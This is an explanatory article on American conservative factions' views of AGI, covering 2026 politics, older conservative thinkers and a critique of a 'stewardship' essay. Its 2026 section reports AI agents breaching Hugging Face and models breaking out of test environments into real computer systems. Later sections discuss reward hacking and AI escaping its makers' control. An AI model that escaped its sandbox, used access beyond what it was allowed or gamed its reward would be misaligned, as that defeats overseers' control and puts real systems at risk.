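# How American Conservatives Have Approached Artificial General Intelligence

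## The American right and the question of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the strict sense, is an AI system that matches or surpasses human beings at any intellectual task. American conservatives disagree about whether anyone should build one. Some want it as soon as possible, largely so that the United States gets it before China. Some want the work stopped. Others argue for stewardship, in which developers hold the technology in trust for everyone else and work within limits set by moral tradition and accountable institutions. The disagreement mattered in practice because Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress while the technology was advancing fast. It continued after the party lost both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections.

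### What the terms mean

*Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, defines AGI more loosely, as AI that exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. The difference between "any" and "a wide range" matters because, according to the same report, OpenAI told journalists around the start of September 2026 that its latest model was AGI. A system could meet the looser definition and still fail at many things people can do, so nobody can judge the claim without first choosing a definition. Conservative writers often don't choose one, and many use "AI" to mean anything from a homework chatbot to a machine more intelligent than its makers.

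Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Researchers worry most about reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* recounts that President Trump renamed AI in general "Super Intelligence" in the autumn of 2026. This made the terms harder to tell apart, because his label also covers ordinary chatbots.

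The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Luke Nicastro, in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (2026), defines alignment more broadly as tying AI to the values and aims of mankind. The difference matters a great deal to a conservative, because a system that did exactly what a San Francisco company wanted would count as aligned under the narrower definition, and that would not reassure someone who distrusts the company.

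Existential risk is the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control over the future. Lost jobs and damaged childhoods are also serious harms, but a society can survive them and try to repair them. Much of the argument on the right depends on which of these harms people have in mind.

### What changed in 2026

Conservatives had tended to treat AI as "either a productivity miracle or a distant science-fiction threat", according to The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism*, but in 2026 the threat no longer looked distant. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, noted that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In July, OpenAI agents reportedly breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation exercise,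 according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, publicly agreed with him. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Hubinger putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, while calling the risk from present models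 low. His estimate is an informed personal judgment, not an experimental result. A few days later Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) backed the idea, according to Nicastro, while Trump called the risk a hoax.

### Who counts as a conservative

In this debate, "conservative" refers more to a coalition than to a doctrine. The coalition includes at least five groups, and they are not all trying to protect the same things.

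Social conservatives put family, religion and moral order first. *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, an essay in the summer 2026 issue of The New Atlantis, uses the economist Thomas Sowell's phrase "constrained vision" to describe what they want to keep. In this view, a person has a finite body and a finite life, is born into one family, and is raised in one place under particular traditions. Those limits are the standard for judging whether a technology is humane, and AI threatens them by making it seem pointless to heed an elder or spend years learning a skill. Work also matters as a source of dignity, not just income. The essay describes how its author chased a Silicon Valley investor down a hallway to ask what small businesses AI would create. After a blank moment, the investor said he meant AI replacements for call centers. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates the essay's explanation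 for the break between traditionalists and technologists, which is their disagreement over what people who lose their jobs to AI are supposed to do instead.

Free-market conservatives want to preserve economic liberty and the growth it brings. An autumn 2025 essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that grassroots conservatism is about families affording a house, a car and some vacations, so populists who tear down the technology industry would hurt the people they mean to defend. This position allows for some regulation, and the same essay conceded that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, with no federal rules to replace them, went too far.

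National-security conservatives want to preserve American superiority over China, a goal the Hudson Institute has tied to the review of export controls that Trump ordered. They can be as eager for powerful AI as any investor, but they still disagree with the industry over who may buy the chips. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that when the administration loosened its chip controls in 2025, former officials from Trump's first term told the commerce secretary that the move endangered America's military and economic edge.

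Both sides of that dispute said they wanted to win the AI race. Anton Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* distinguishes four meanings of winning. In a military victory, the government takes over frontier development and gains decisive weapons superiority. A diplomatic victory means keeping the lead and trading access to the technology for concessions. An economic victory means selling American AI and chips as widely as possible, and Leicht uses this aim to explain why David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, scrapped the Biden-era limits on chip exports. In a cultural victory, American models become so cheap and common that most of the world uses them and absorbs American values. Restricting exports serves the diplomatic aim but hinders the economic one, so conservatives who agree on winning the race can still disagree about policy.

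The populist right sets ordinary workers and the nation against corporate and political elites. Its best-known voices on AI are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist who hosts the *War Room* podcast. Populists have begun to fit AI into arguments their audience already knows. At a debate in Dallas on September 9, 2026, Bannon's ally Joe Allen called the data center an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" (Smith, 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). According to Gizmodo, he meant that AI companies were using data centers to train replacements for American workers.

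Allen's opponent that night, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, belongs to the tech right, a group of investors, founders and officials who joined the Republican coalition from the technology industry. The Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade* names Elon Musk, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Sacks among the group's leading figures. The tech right is focused more on speeding up growth and discovery than on conserving what exists, and it regards most legal limits as an obstacle.

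Some people straddle these divisions, notably Vice President J. D. Vance. Asked in 2025 about the proposed ban on state AI laws, he said he "could kinda go both ways". Henry Farrell, in *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, took Vance's repeated denials of any tension between technologists and "common good" conservatives as excellent evidence that the tension was serious. Commentators disagree about whether the coalition can last. City Journal compared the tech right and the populists to the libertarians and traditionalists whom the political theorist Frank Meyer united in the 1960s under the name "fusionism". It argued that a common enemy on the left would hold them together, as it had Meyer's two sides. The New Atlantis essay treats the coalition's collapse as inevitable because the parties disagree about what a human being is.

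### Two maps of the debate

The five groups describe where people come from. Two attempts in 2026 to chart what they think about AI came out quite differently.

*How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Nicastro's August article in The American Conservative, describes three camps. The skeptics, mostly from the religious and populist right, see more danger than opportunity in rapid development. They fear for workers and families, and they fear the power that a small unaccountable elite would gain. They tend to propose specific limits, such as restricting minors' access to chatbots or the construction of data centers. The skeptics include Hawley and two governors with more establishment reputations, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah.

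The techno-optimists, who include Sacks and Andreessen, expect cures for disease and enormous growth, and believe that hesitation would let China dominate the century. They want federal law to override state law and as little regulation as possible. Nicastro considers this camp the smallest but very influential, because it has money and people in high office.

The largest camp lies between the two and includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. It is instinctively pro-business and usually sides with the techno-optimists while making minor concessions to the skeptics. For instance, it will ask data centers to pay more for their electricity but will not restrict their construction. Nicastro believes Senator Ted Cruz of Texas is in this camp because he is weighing competing interests. Many others are there because they know or care little about the subject, which also makes them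 open to persuasion.

Bret Swanson and Jay Richards had taken another approach in June, in the Heritage Foundation's *Technology and the Human Person* (2026). Instead of camps they describe several axes of opinion, three of which they spell out:

- **How fast and how deep the change is.** "Deflationists" think recent AI is not all that different from earlier technology and may soon stall. "Inflationists" think it will upend civilization, perhaps within a couple of years.
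- **Whether the change is good.** At one extreme are transhumanists, who hope to use technology to exceed the biological limits of human beings. At the other are neo-Luddites, who see new technology as almost entirely bad.
- **How dangerous AI is.** Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, fear extinction and want aggressive intervention by governments and international bodies. Accelerationists think people can block or defeat dangerous AI and that the benefits will far outweigh the risks.

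The second and third axes are separate because a person can expect AI to do great good on balance and still think it might kill everyone. Swanson and Richards look for wise policy somewhere between the extremes.

Bannon fits on both maps. Nicastro cites his warning of "technofeudalism" as a theme of the skeptics. He is clearly an inflationist on Heritage's first axis, since Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* quotes him predicting "the most fundamental, radical transformation" in human history. He is also near the fearful end of the danger axis. NonZero Newsletter noted that he signed a public statement against building superintelligence without confidence that it will be safe. He is hostile on the question of whether AI is good, but he is not a neo-Luddite, because he has said he wants AI made by people who put the country and its citizens first.

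Sacks fits easily among the techno-optimists, but he can be placed on only some of the axes. NonZero Newsletter's *The China Chip Rorschach Test* calls him the most influential of the "carefree accelerationists", people who hold that the faster AI advances, the better. That description establishes his position on benefit and danger, but not on the first axis. Someone can want speed whether they believe AI is about to transform everything or consider it a useful, fairly ordinary technology that needs no special rules.

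Brad Littlejohn, who advises the socially conservative policy group Alliance for a Better Future, is a skeptic in Nicastro's classification. He leans inflationist, since he speaks of an "AI revolution" and compares its unconstrained development to a runaway train. He grants that AI may have benefits but dwells on its harms, and those he names are present harms to children, workers and communities. He does not fit well on Heritage's danger axis, because the people at its fearful end are worried about extinction.

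The maps group people differently. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official now at OpenAI, wrote that "we are living through a takeoff", which puts him close to Bannon on pace. Nicastro puts them in opposite camps because he sorts mainly by what people want done. He puts Bannon and Littlejohn in the same camp, and they could support the same bill on children's chatbots, but a proof that engineers can control superintelligence would answer part of Bannon's complaint and none of Littlejohn's. Nicastro's map is probably the better guide to how a legislator will vote this year, but Heritage's is more useful for guessing what might change someone's mind.

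Another weakness of Heritage's danger axis is that its fearful end combines a belief (AI may kill us) with a social type (the secular effective altruist) and a remedy (intervention by bodies as remote as the United Nations). Bannon holds the belief, but he is not a secular effective altruist and does not favor that kind of intervention.

Nicastro's and Heritage's classifications also don't treat trust in the AI companies as a separate question. In September 2026, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described other Republicans who dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a grab for money but deeply distrusted the largest AI companies. These interviews can't show how common either view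 is. Still, a legislator who isn't worried about the technology but distrusts the companies fits poorly among Nicastro's techno-optimists, who tend to equate the companies' interests with the nation's. None of Heritage's three axes would capture that distrust.

### Why left and right do not predict the answer

Leicht argues that AI policy comes more easily to the left. A progressive who favors regulation, distrusts large corporations and sides with unions can apply all of those views to AI, and they mostly support the same policies. The corresponding conservative views conflict. A conservative who favors small government but distrusts the technology companies has reasons both to leave AI developers alone and to intervene. One who wants to protect American jobs and keep ahead of China may need to slow the spread of AI for the first goal and speed it up for the second.

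Conservatives usually avoid choosing between big government and big business by favoring competition among many smaller firms. Leicht doubts this is possible with frontier AI, which needs so much capital and talent that a few giant developers would dominate even an open market. A government able to steer them would have to grow, so conservatives must compromise on something they normally defend either way. This explains why more than 60 Trump allies, as The American Conservative notes, urged the president to require government testing and approval of powerful models before release.

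Many members of the tech right joined recently and for their own reasons. Andreessen says the Biden administration was close to confining AI to two or three government-approved providers. According to the Heritage Foundation paper, alarm over this moved much of a famously liberal industry toward Trump in 2024. These newcomers share social conservatives' fear of Democratic regulators, but not necessarily their views on family or work.

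These positions have led to alliances across the parties. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont socialist, both headlined the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026. Kate Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), which maps both parties, describes a "populist horseshoe" in which left-wing and MAGA populists oppose the tech right over data centers. The two groups of populists agree much less on their reasons, and opposition to a local data center often comes from worry about electricity bills and noise rather than any view about AGI.

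The old partisan divide may yet return. The day after the midterms, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, putting her at odds with a Republican president committed to racing China. If the Democratic Party adopts that program, some Republicans who now share the worry will come under pressure to drop it. Nicastro wrote in August that politicians and voters were still making up their minds about AI, which is the best reason to think the present pattern could change quickly.

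## Older conservative arguments about technology

Conservatives writing about AI mostly reuse arguments that earlier writers made about something else, such as the French Revolution, factories, cars, eugenics or communism. Most of those writers urged caution. A smaller group, closer to the free-market wing of today's coalition, trusted inventors to do good if governments left them alone. Some of this reasoning applies to AI almost unchanged, but some of it assumes that machines only do what people use them for, which may not be true of AGI.

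### Burke's partnership

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the Irish-born British statesman Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries. He agreed that society is a contract, but not one that can be dissolved at will, like an agreement between merchants to trade in pepper and coffee. Its purposes include science, art and virtue, which no single generation can complete, so he called society a partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn. He argued that the living may not break up what they inherited merely because they expect an improvement. The only exception he allowed was a necessity so plain that it "admits no discussion, and demands no evidence".

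The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* applies Burke's partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn to AGI and concludes that the living might decline to build some capabilities. Burke's reasoning arguably fits AGI better than it fit the French Revolution, because France survived its revolution and humanity could not recover from extinction. Burke allowed an exception only for a necessity so plain that it needs no argument. People who hold that America must build AGI because China otherwise will are claiming a kind of necessity, but their claim needs too much argument to meet that standard.

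Burke's idea of society as a partnership among the dead, the living and the unborn can't settle a dispute between two people who both speak for the unborn. If AI would cure diseases, delaying it would harm future generations too. Burke puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something irreversible, so his argument has little bearing on an ordinary chatbot that a company can quickly withdraw.

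### The Agrarians and Kirk on industrial change

In 1930 twelve Southern writers, the Southern Agrarians, published *I'll Take My Stand*, a defense of farm life against industry. They set out their shared case in its introduction, *A Statement of Principles*. They rejected engineers' assumption that saving labor is pure gain, because it treats work as an evil and only the product as good. Work fills so much of life, they argued, that people ought to be able to enjoy it. They also thought that a new machine "does not emancipate the laborers in that industry so much as it evicts them". They conceded that a new industry would soon hire the evicted, but objected that inventors would keep supplying more devices with no final goal, putting workers through the same upheaval again and again.

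The forecast of growing instability has not held up well, since American living standards rose enormously over the following decades. The Agrarians also took the older South as their model without mentioning the enslaved people whose labor had supported it, a serious omission in an argument about whether work makes people happy. They listed the practical questions, including what laws to pass, but proposed no answers.

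One part of the Agrarians' argument might not hold for AGI. They took for granted that displaced workers would be rehired in new industries, but AGI could also do much of the work there.

Winters (2011), in *Toward an Environmental Conservatism*, traces the Agrarians' ideas into the work of Richard Weaver, an important postwar traditionalist. Some recent writing on AI also echoes the Agrarians. The essay on the "Tech–Trad Alliance" defended work as a source of dignity in much the same way, and Front Porch Republic, a magazine with the motto "Place. Limits. Liberty.", had published dozens of pieces on AI by August 2026. These resemblances suggest the Agrarians' influence but don't prove that the writers have read them.

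Russell Kirk, whose book *The Conservative Mind* (1953) gave postwar traditionalists an intellectual ancestry, has a more visible following. In a November 1962 newspaper column, *The Mechanical Jacobin*, he compared the car to the Jacobins, the most radical faction of the French Revolution. He wrote that it was tearing apart everything from courting customs to public architecture, and that it was "the more powerful for being insensate", presumably because it could not be reasoned with. Kirk recalled meeting the first Henry Ford, who had obliterated the countryside of his own boyhood "without willing it" and preserved a piece of old America as a museum. Ford had tried to soften the change by restoring small water mills and giving his workers garden plots, but his successors abandoned these efforts when he died. An AI founder's personal promise of restraint might similarly lapse under a successor.

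Kirk criticized the car as a "mechanical Jacobin" in one short column, and Plough's *Who Needs a Car* notes that he wrote very little about cars. Other conservatives like cars, including a writer in The American Conservative who said he was glad to have his mechanical Jacobin because half of America is open road.

In *Conservatism Against the Machine*, Lucchese (2025) applies Kirk's ideas to the AI debate. He objects both to companies that release AI without regard for its consequences and to Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist who urges readers to abandon the whole technological order. Lucchese points out that most people can't do that, and he credits Kirk with seeing that a reactionary is a frustrated utopian who prefers an ideal society to a good one. Lucchese would put the effort into family, church and community instead. His outlook is coherent, but he offers no way to tell which AI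 systems a healthy community should accept.

### Lewis on power over nature

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian apologist, had eugenics and propaganda in mind when he wrote *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He objected to the phrase "man's power over nature" because it suggests a power that everyone shares, though he denied that he was attacking science. He argued that some people hold the power and can choose whether to let others benefit. Aircraft and radio served ordinary people, but also made them targets for bombs and propaganda.

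Lewis then extended the argument to later generations. Every generation shapes the next, but one that could design its descendants completely would leave them weaker, however wonderful their machines, because it would already have decided how they would use them. Only a small group within that generation, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would do the designing. The result would be "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

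Teachers had always molded the young, but they answered to the same moral law that they taught. Lewis called this law the Tao, a Chinese term, because he found versions of it in many civilizations. The Conditioners would stand outside it. They would be deciding what sort of conscience other people should have, so they couldn't use conscience to decide. "Duty itself is up for trial," Lewis wrote, and "it cannot also be the judge." Without moral reasons, they could act only on their own impulses. Impulses are part of nature, so the final conquest of nature would leave everyone subject to nature. The Conditioners need not be wicked, and some of their impulses might be kind, but they would have no grounds for preferring those to the others.

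The weakest step in Lewis's argument is from explaining conscience to discarding it. A person can learn how evolution and upbringing gave her a sense of fairness and still think fairness matters, just as knowing how children learn arithmetic does not make the answers less correct. Lewis's full scenario also requires a technique that nobody can resist. He thanked the "beneficent obstinacy" of mothers, nurses and children for defeating earlier schemes, and chatbot users can also resist.

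These objections do not refute the political half of the argument. A small number of people at a few companies decide how a chatbot will answer moral questions from hundreds of millions of users. Success at alignment in the narrow sense would only make their control more precise. John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician with a large evangelical readership in America, draws on Lewis in his book about AI, *2084* (2020). Senator Josh Hawley's attacks on transhumanism resemble Lewis's argument, whether or not they derive from it.

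### Voegelin on heaven by politics

During the Cold War, the magazine National Review sold buttons that read "Don't immanentize the eschaton!" The eschaton is the perfected state that Christians expect God to bring about at the end of time, and to immanentize it is to try to produce it within history. Conservatives usually credit the slogan to Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who fled Austria after the Nazis took over. But the magazine's founder, William F. Buckley Jr., seems to have come up with the wording as a joke, according to Public Discourse (2025). Voegelin himself wrote of "the fallacious immanentization of the Christian eschaton" in a passage of *The New Science of Politics* (1952) that appears in VoegelinView's *Gnosticism*.

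Voegelin started from the Christian doctrine that perfection lies beyond history. A thinker who moves that perfection into the future of this world will see history as having a goal that a clever person can know, and politics as the means of reaching it. He considered this a fallacy because the future is unknown, so nobody can know the shape of history as a whole. Thinkers commit this fallacy to different degrees. Thomas More knew that his Utopia could not be realized. Later idealists hoped to abolish war or poverty, and Marx expected a revolution to transform human nature.

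Owen Yingling, a student at the University of Chicago, drew on Voegelin in Compact (2025) after House Republicans voted for the ten-year ban on state AI rules. He accused the party of joining a project to build a "digital eschaton", citing Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has promised a "magic intelligence in the sky", and the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who advised people to embrace their succession by AI. He proposed a mild remedy, which was to have the ban expire after two years, and reminded Republicans that they had supported targeted laws on genetic discrimination and children's privacy online. First Things' *The Singularity Has Already Happened* makes a more theological version of the warning, arguing that "transcendence cannot be engineered".

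Voegelin's argument is much more useful for judging promises about AGI than for judging forecasts. Calling AGI a false religion does not show that the project will fail, because people with mistaken religious hopes for superintelligence could still build it, and many engineers presumably work on AI because the job is interesting and pays well. A conservative could make the same charge against people who predict human extinction, since they also foresee an end of the world, but the charge would not show whether they are right.

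Even admirers of Voegelin have questioned his broader theory. He named the disorder "Gnosticism", after an ancient religious movement whose followers sought salvation through secret knowledge. VoegelinView's *The Concept of Gnosticism and the Analysis of Spiritual Disorder* praises his analysis but abandons the concept, partly because scholars now understand the historical Gnostics better and partly because Voegelin's own approach changed.

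### A council and a journal

President George W. Bush gave these arguments a formal place in the federal government in 2001, when he created the President's Council on Bioethics. Its chairman was Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago who had drawn on Lewis in his writing about biology. The council's best-known report, *Beyond Therapy* (2003), dealt with drugs and genetic techniques that might give healthy people better children, stronger performance, longer lives and happier moods.

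Regulators normally ask whether a treatment is safe, freely chosen and fairly available. Kass and his colleagues thought that a technique could meet all three standards and still do harm. An athlete who wins with the help of a drug has less claim to the victory as his own. Parents who select a child's traits may find it harder to welcome the child they get. The same reasoning easily applies to a student who freely uses a safe, cheap chatbot and ends up with an essay that isn't hers. But the council was considering things that people do to their own bodies and minds, so it had no reason to ask what happens when a technology has goals of its own.

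The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute in Washington, began publishing The New Atlantis in the same year that *Beyond Therapy* appeared. The journal's founding editor, Eric Cohen, also worked for the council, and he wanted to give the same moral and political scrutiny to technology in general. He took the journal's name from Francis Bacon's story of an island where scientists pursue mastery over nature. Besides Kass, the editors had a model in The Public Interest, a policy quarterly whose founders had worried decades earlier about what automation would do to employment. When the quarterly closed in 2005, the editors acknowledged an "enormous debt" to it in *Science, Technology, and The Public Interest*.

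### Gilder, Postrel and the case for invention

George Gilder gave the religious and free-market right a reason to welcome computers. In *Wealth and Poverty* (1981) he argued that growth depends on entrepreneurs who invest money and effort before they can know the return. Planners can't replace them, he argued, because nobody has the relevant knowledge until someone has taken the risk. In *Microcosm* (1989) he applied this to the microchip. A chip is made of little more than sand, so nearly all its value comes from its design, and Gilder concluded that wealth was coming to depend on mind rather than matter. He expected cheap chips to shift power from governments and large organizations to individuals.

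So far, frontier AI has instead concentrated in the few giant developers that Leicht described. Gilder's premises also make him an odd ally for anyone trying to build AGI. If only human minds can create, machines won't match them. Gilder drew that conclusion in *Gaming AI* (2020), where he denied that AI can think but expected it to improve work. Bret Swanson, who co-wrote the Heritage paper on technology and the human person, used to edit Gilder's technology newsletter.

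Virginia Postrel is a libertarian, not a conservative, but the pro-technology right has found her vocabulary useful. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) she contrasted "dynamists", who welcome open-ended trial and error, with "stasists", who want a stable or controlled future. Stasists may be reactionaries who long for an earlier way of life or technocrats who want experts to manage change. Postrel sided with the dynamists mainly because, she argued, useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no central authority can predict which inventions will turn out well. A society therefore learns more by letting people experiment under simple rules and drop what fails. She noticed that this division put some right-wing traditionalists on the same side as left-wing environmentalists, much as the fight over data centers does now. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute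 makes a similar distinction in arguing for faster progress.

Postrel's argument for trial and error is strong when people can survive and correct their mistakes. Users of a tutoring program or a medical chatbot, for example, can complain, switch or sue. The argument gives no guidance about a mistake that ends human control, because nobody could then correct it. A dynamist can fairly reply that people have predicted catastrophe from many inventions, and that the cures lost to a ban go unreported. That reply is a reason to think a disaster less likely, but people still couldn't correct one if it happened.

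*Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?*, an essay in The New Atlantis, tries to join the two traditions. It starts from the premise that agrarian nostalgia persuades almost nobody, because few people will give up modern comforts. It draws on Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik, who found two Adams in Genesis, one charged with mastering his surroundings and the other contemplative and bound to God. If both are part of human nature, a conservative need not treat invention as rebellion. The essay's practical proposals include research into longer-lasting building materials and treating internet infrastructure as a public utility, so that local communities could refuse upgrades they think harmful. Such local control would be hard to apply to a frontier model that one company trains once and serves to the whole country.

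### Machines that act on their own

In 2011, The New Atlantis published an exchange on a problem that the older writers had not needed to face. It opened with *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, by Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University. Rubin wrote about "Friendly AI", the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI that would be reliably benevolent. Yudkowsky wanted a system that would learn from its programmers and mostly leave individuals to decide what was good for themselves, and he did not try to write down a complete account of the good.

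Rubin thought this led to a dilemma. A machine that learns morality from people will pick up their confusions and disagreements, and the reliability of an average person may not be good enough for a machine with great power. If the machine becomes wiser than people, some of its decisions will look wrong to them, and they will have no way to tell superior judgment from a malfunction. Rubin found more insight in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, which introduced the word "robot". Čapek's robots kill all but one human being after a series of mostly well-meant decisions by their makers. One scientist, for example, wants the robots to feel pain so that they will take better care of their bodies.

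Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (2011), replied with the case of a robot babysitter. When a child wants ice cream, the robot has to weigh the child's health and mood, what the parents would want, and how much force to use if the child simply takes it. They argued that engineers would have to settle ethics before they could guarantee a good decision every time, and that more computing power can't settle ethics when people disagree about what to value. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they added that living things have purposes because they have needs, such as hunger, so a machine without longings like ours could not understand us or be our friend. They also warned libertarians that the case for individual liberty supposes that human beings are the only rational creatures, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already suggested building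 an "AI Nanny".

The babysitter example proves less than Keiper and Schulman wanted. Teenagers babysit without first settling questions of ethics, and current chatbots give passable advice about ice cream. But Keiper and Schulman were asking for a guarantee, which no developer can offer. The appeal to longing is harder to use, because a system can pursue a goal effectively without wanting anything in the human sense. Yudkowsky had already said that resentment was part of humanity's evolutionary inheritance and that an AI could be dangerous without it. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face breach, for example, need not have resented anyone.

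Lewis's account also doesn't cover this case, because he assumed that every power over nature belonged to some group of people. If a system escaped its makers' control, they would be subject to it along with everyone else, and replacing them with better people would no longer help. Burke's caution about irreversible steps fits this case better, because it does not depend on who or what does the harm.

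## The stewardship argument, step by step

A steward looks after something that belongs to someone else. A trustee who runs a child's inheritance, for example, may invest the money but may not gamble with it. Some conservatives want AI developers to work under a similar duty. *A Conservative Approach to AGI* makes the most compact case for this. The essay appeared in The American Mind, an online magazine of the Claremont Institute, which promotes the principles of the American Founding. The essay rejects both a "utopian embrace" of AGI and a "Luddite rejection" of it, and calls the alternative stewardship.

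### The premises and the principles

The author uses AGI in the strict sense. Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Human beings are flawed, and nothing they design will be perfect.
2. Makers pass their flaws to what they make, so an AGI may pursue bad goals.
3. Power in flawed hands needs limits. The Founders held this of government, because the men who run it are no more angelic than the men they govern.
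4. An AGI would have enormous power. It could "instantly begin improving its own capabilities" and end up as far above human intelligence as humans are above snails.
5. People must therefore constrain AGI, and must do it before the machine exists.

The author grants that AI forecasters have been wrong for decades but thinks warnings of extinction deserve attention when they come from the people building the technology.

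Three principles follow. The first is "subsidiarity with coordination", under which the states experiment with AI policy while the federal government works with other countries on existential risks. The second is that American leadership must involve more than winning a race, so developers must build American values such as liberty, dignity and the consent of the governed into AI itself. The third is a duty to later generations, which the author takes from Burke. Here the author concedes that people might choose not to build every capability, "especially those which could escape our control".

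The author also calls the pursuit of AGI a new religion, citing a line attributed to G. K. Chesterton that men who stop believing in God "become capable of believing in anything". Chesterton probably never wrote it. It most likely comes from a 1937 study of him by the Belgian writer Émile Cammaerts, who put a similar sentence of his own between quotations from the Father Brown stories. The argument doesn't depend on the line. But as with Voegelin, calling the pursuit of AGI a false religion doesn't establish whether the machine will work.

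### Is misalignment a kind of sin?

Premise 2 rests on the phrase "original sin in silicon". In Christian teaching, original sin is a fault in human nature that people inherit from their ancestors. They don't pass it on to the things they make. The phrase may still be a good analogy, but it doesn't explain misalignment without an account of how the fault gets into the machine.

One way AI systems come to behave badly does resemble inheritance. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including lies, flattery and prejudice, and the models learn to reproduce them. Bad behavior can also arise without any human vice, when a developer rewards a system for something easy to measure and the system finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

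There is also a consideration against the analogy. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the less an AI's motives resemble human ones, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a given case. If so, a machine that had inherited human nature, including its sins, might be easier to live with than one that hadn't, because people have long experience of greed and vanity and have designed courts and constitutions to cope with both.

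The remedy depends on why machines go wrong. The country needs better makers if the cause is wicked ones, but if nobody can yet specify or check a goal precisely, better makers will fail too, and the country needs better tests and more time. The author's phrase suggests the first remedy, though the author's general suspicion of perfect systems fits the second well.

The essay also strengthens its claim without giving a new reason. At first AI "could well inherit our flawed intentions", but in the next paragraph our creations "will inherit our fallen nature". The weaker claim is easier to defend and is all the argument needs, because a serious chance of bad goals in a very powerful system is already a good reason for limits.

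### Madison and the snails

Premise 3 echoes James Madison, who wrote in *Federalist* No. 51 that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Madison's remedy was to divide power among officials whose ambitions would check one another. This works because the officials have roughly equal abilities and voters understand enough of what they do to remove them. Snails can't check people's power or understand what people are doing. If an AGI became as superior to people as the author fears, no human committee could audit it, and the only dependable limit would be not to build it. The comparison with snails therefore supports a more drastic conclusion than the one the author draws.

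Madison's remedy is more likely to work with a system at about the human level. Rival developers' systems could check each other's work. In the Heritage Foundation paper, Swanson and Richards hope that competition among AIs will prevent a "woke AI monopoly" and make it easier to verify sources. But systems trained on similar text by similar methods might share the same fault, and then none of them would catch it.

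Premise 3 is strongest when applied to the developers. They are flawed people with a great deal of power, which is the case Madison had in mind. Someone can accept limits on them without having a view about what goes on inside the machine.

### How fast is "instantly"?

The author's literal claim is only that an AGI could start improving itself immediately, not that it would finish immediately. But the author also compares the process to an avalanche and says the only guardrails will be those in place before it starts, which makes sense only if the process is very quick.

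The evidence from 2026 fits a gradual process better. By Amodei's account, AI took four years to take over most of the coding at major AI companies. So AI was already helping to build better AI before anyone had an undisputed AGI, and people were involved throughout. AI research also takes more than code, since developers have to choose experiments, run them on scarce chips, and wait for the results. Developers need data centers too, and an AI system can't settle local disputes over those by improving itself. Swanson and Richards cite an estimate that companies will spend $7.6 trillion on data centers and power over five years. One of the projects, Stratos in Box Elder County, Utah, would cover about 40,000 acres, and critics there have questioned the oversight of its water and who has the final say, according to The American Conservative.

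AI can also improve without new construction, because researchers can find better methods for the chips they already own. If AI systems did most of that research, progress could become very fast for a while. Nothing that happened in 2026 rules this out, but the evidence does count against the idea that it would happen instantly, and against the idea that nobody could add a safeguard once it had begun. This favors stewardship, which relies on institutions that act slowly.

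### Augmenting people or replacing them

The author wants AI that "augments human judgment rather than replacing it". This fits awkwardly with the essay's opening definition, since a machine that matches people at every task can do anyone's whole job. The physicist Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that full AGI would combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. He argues that this combination makes people so effective and would also let digital systems replace them wholesale.

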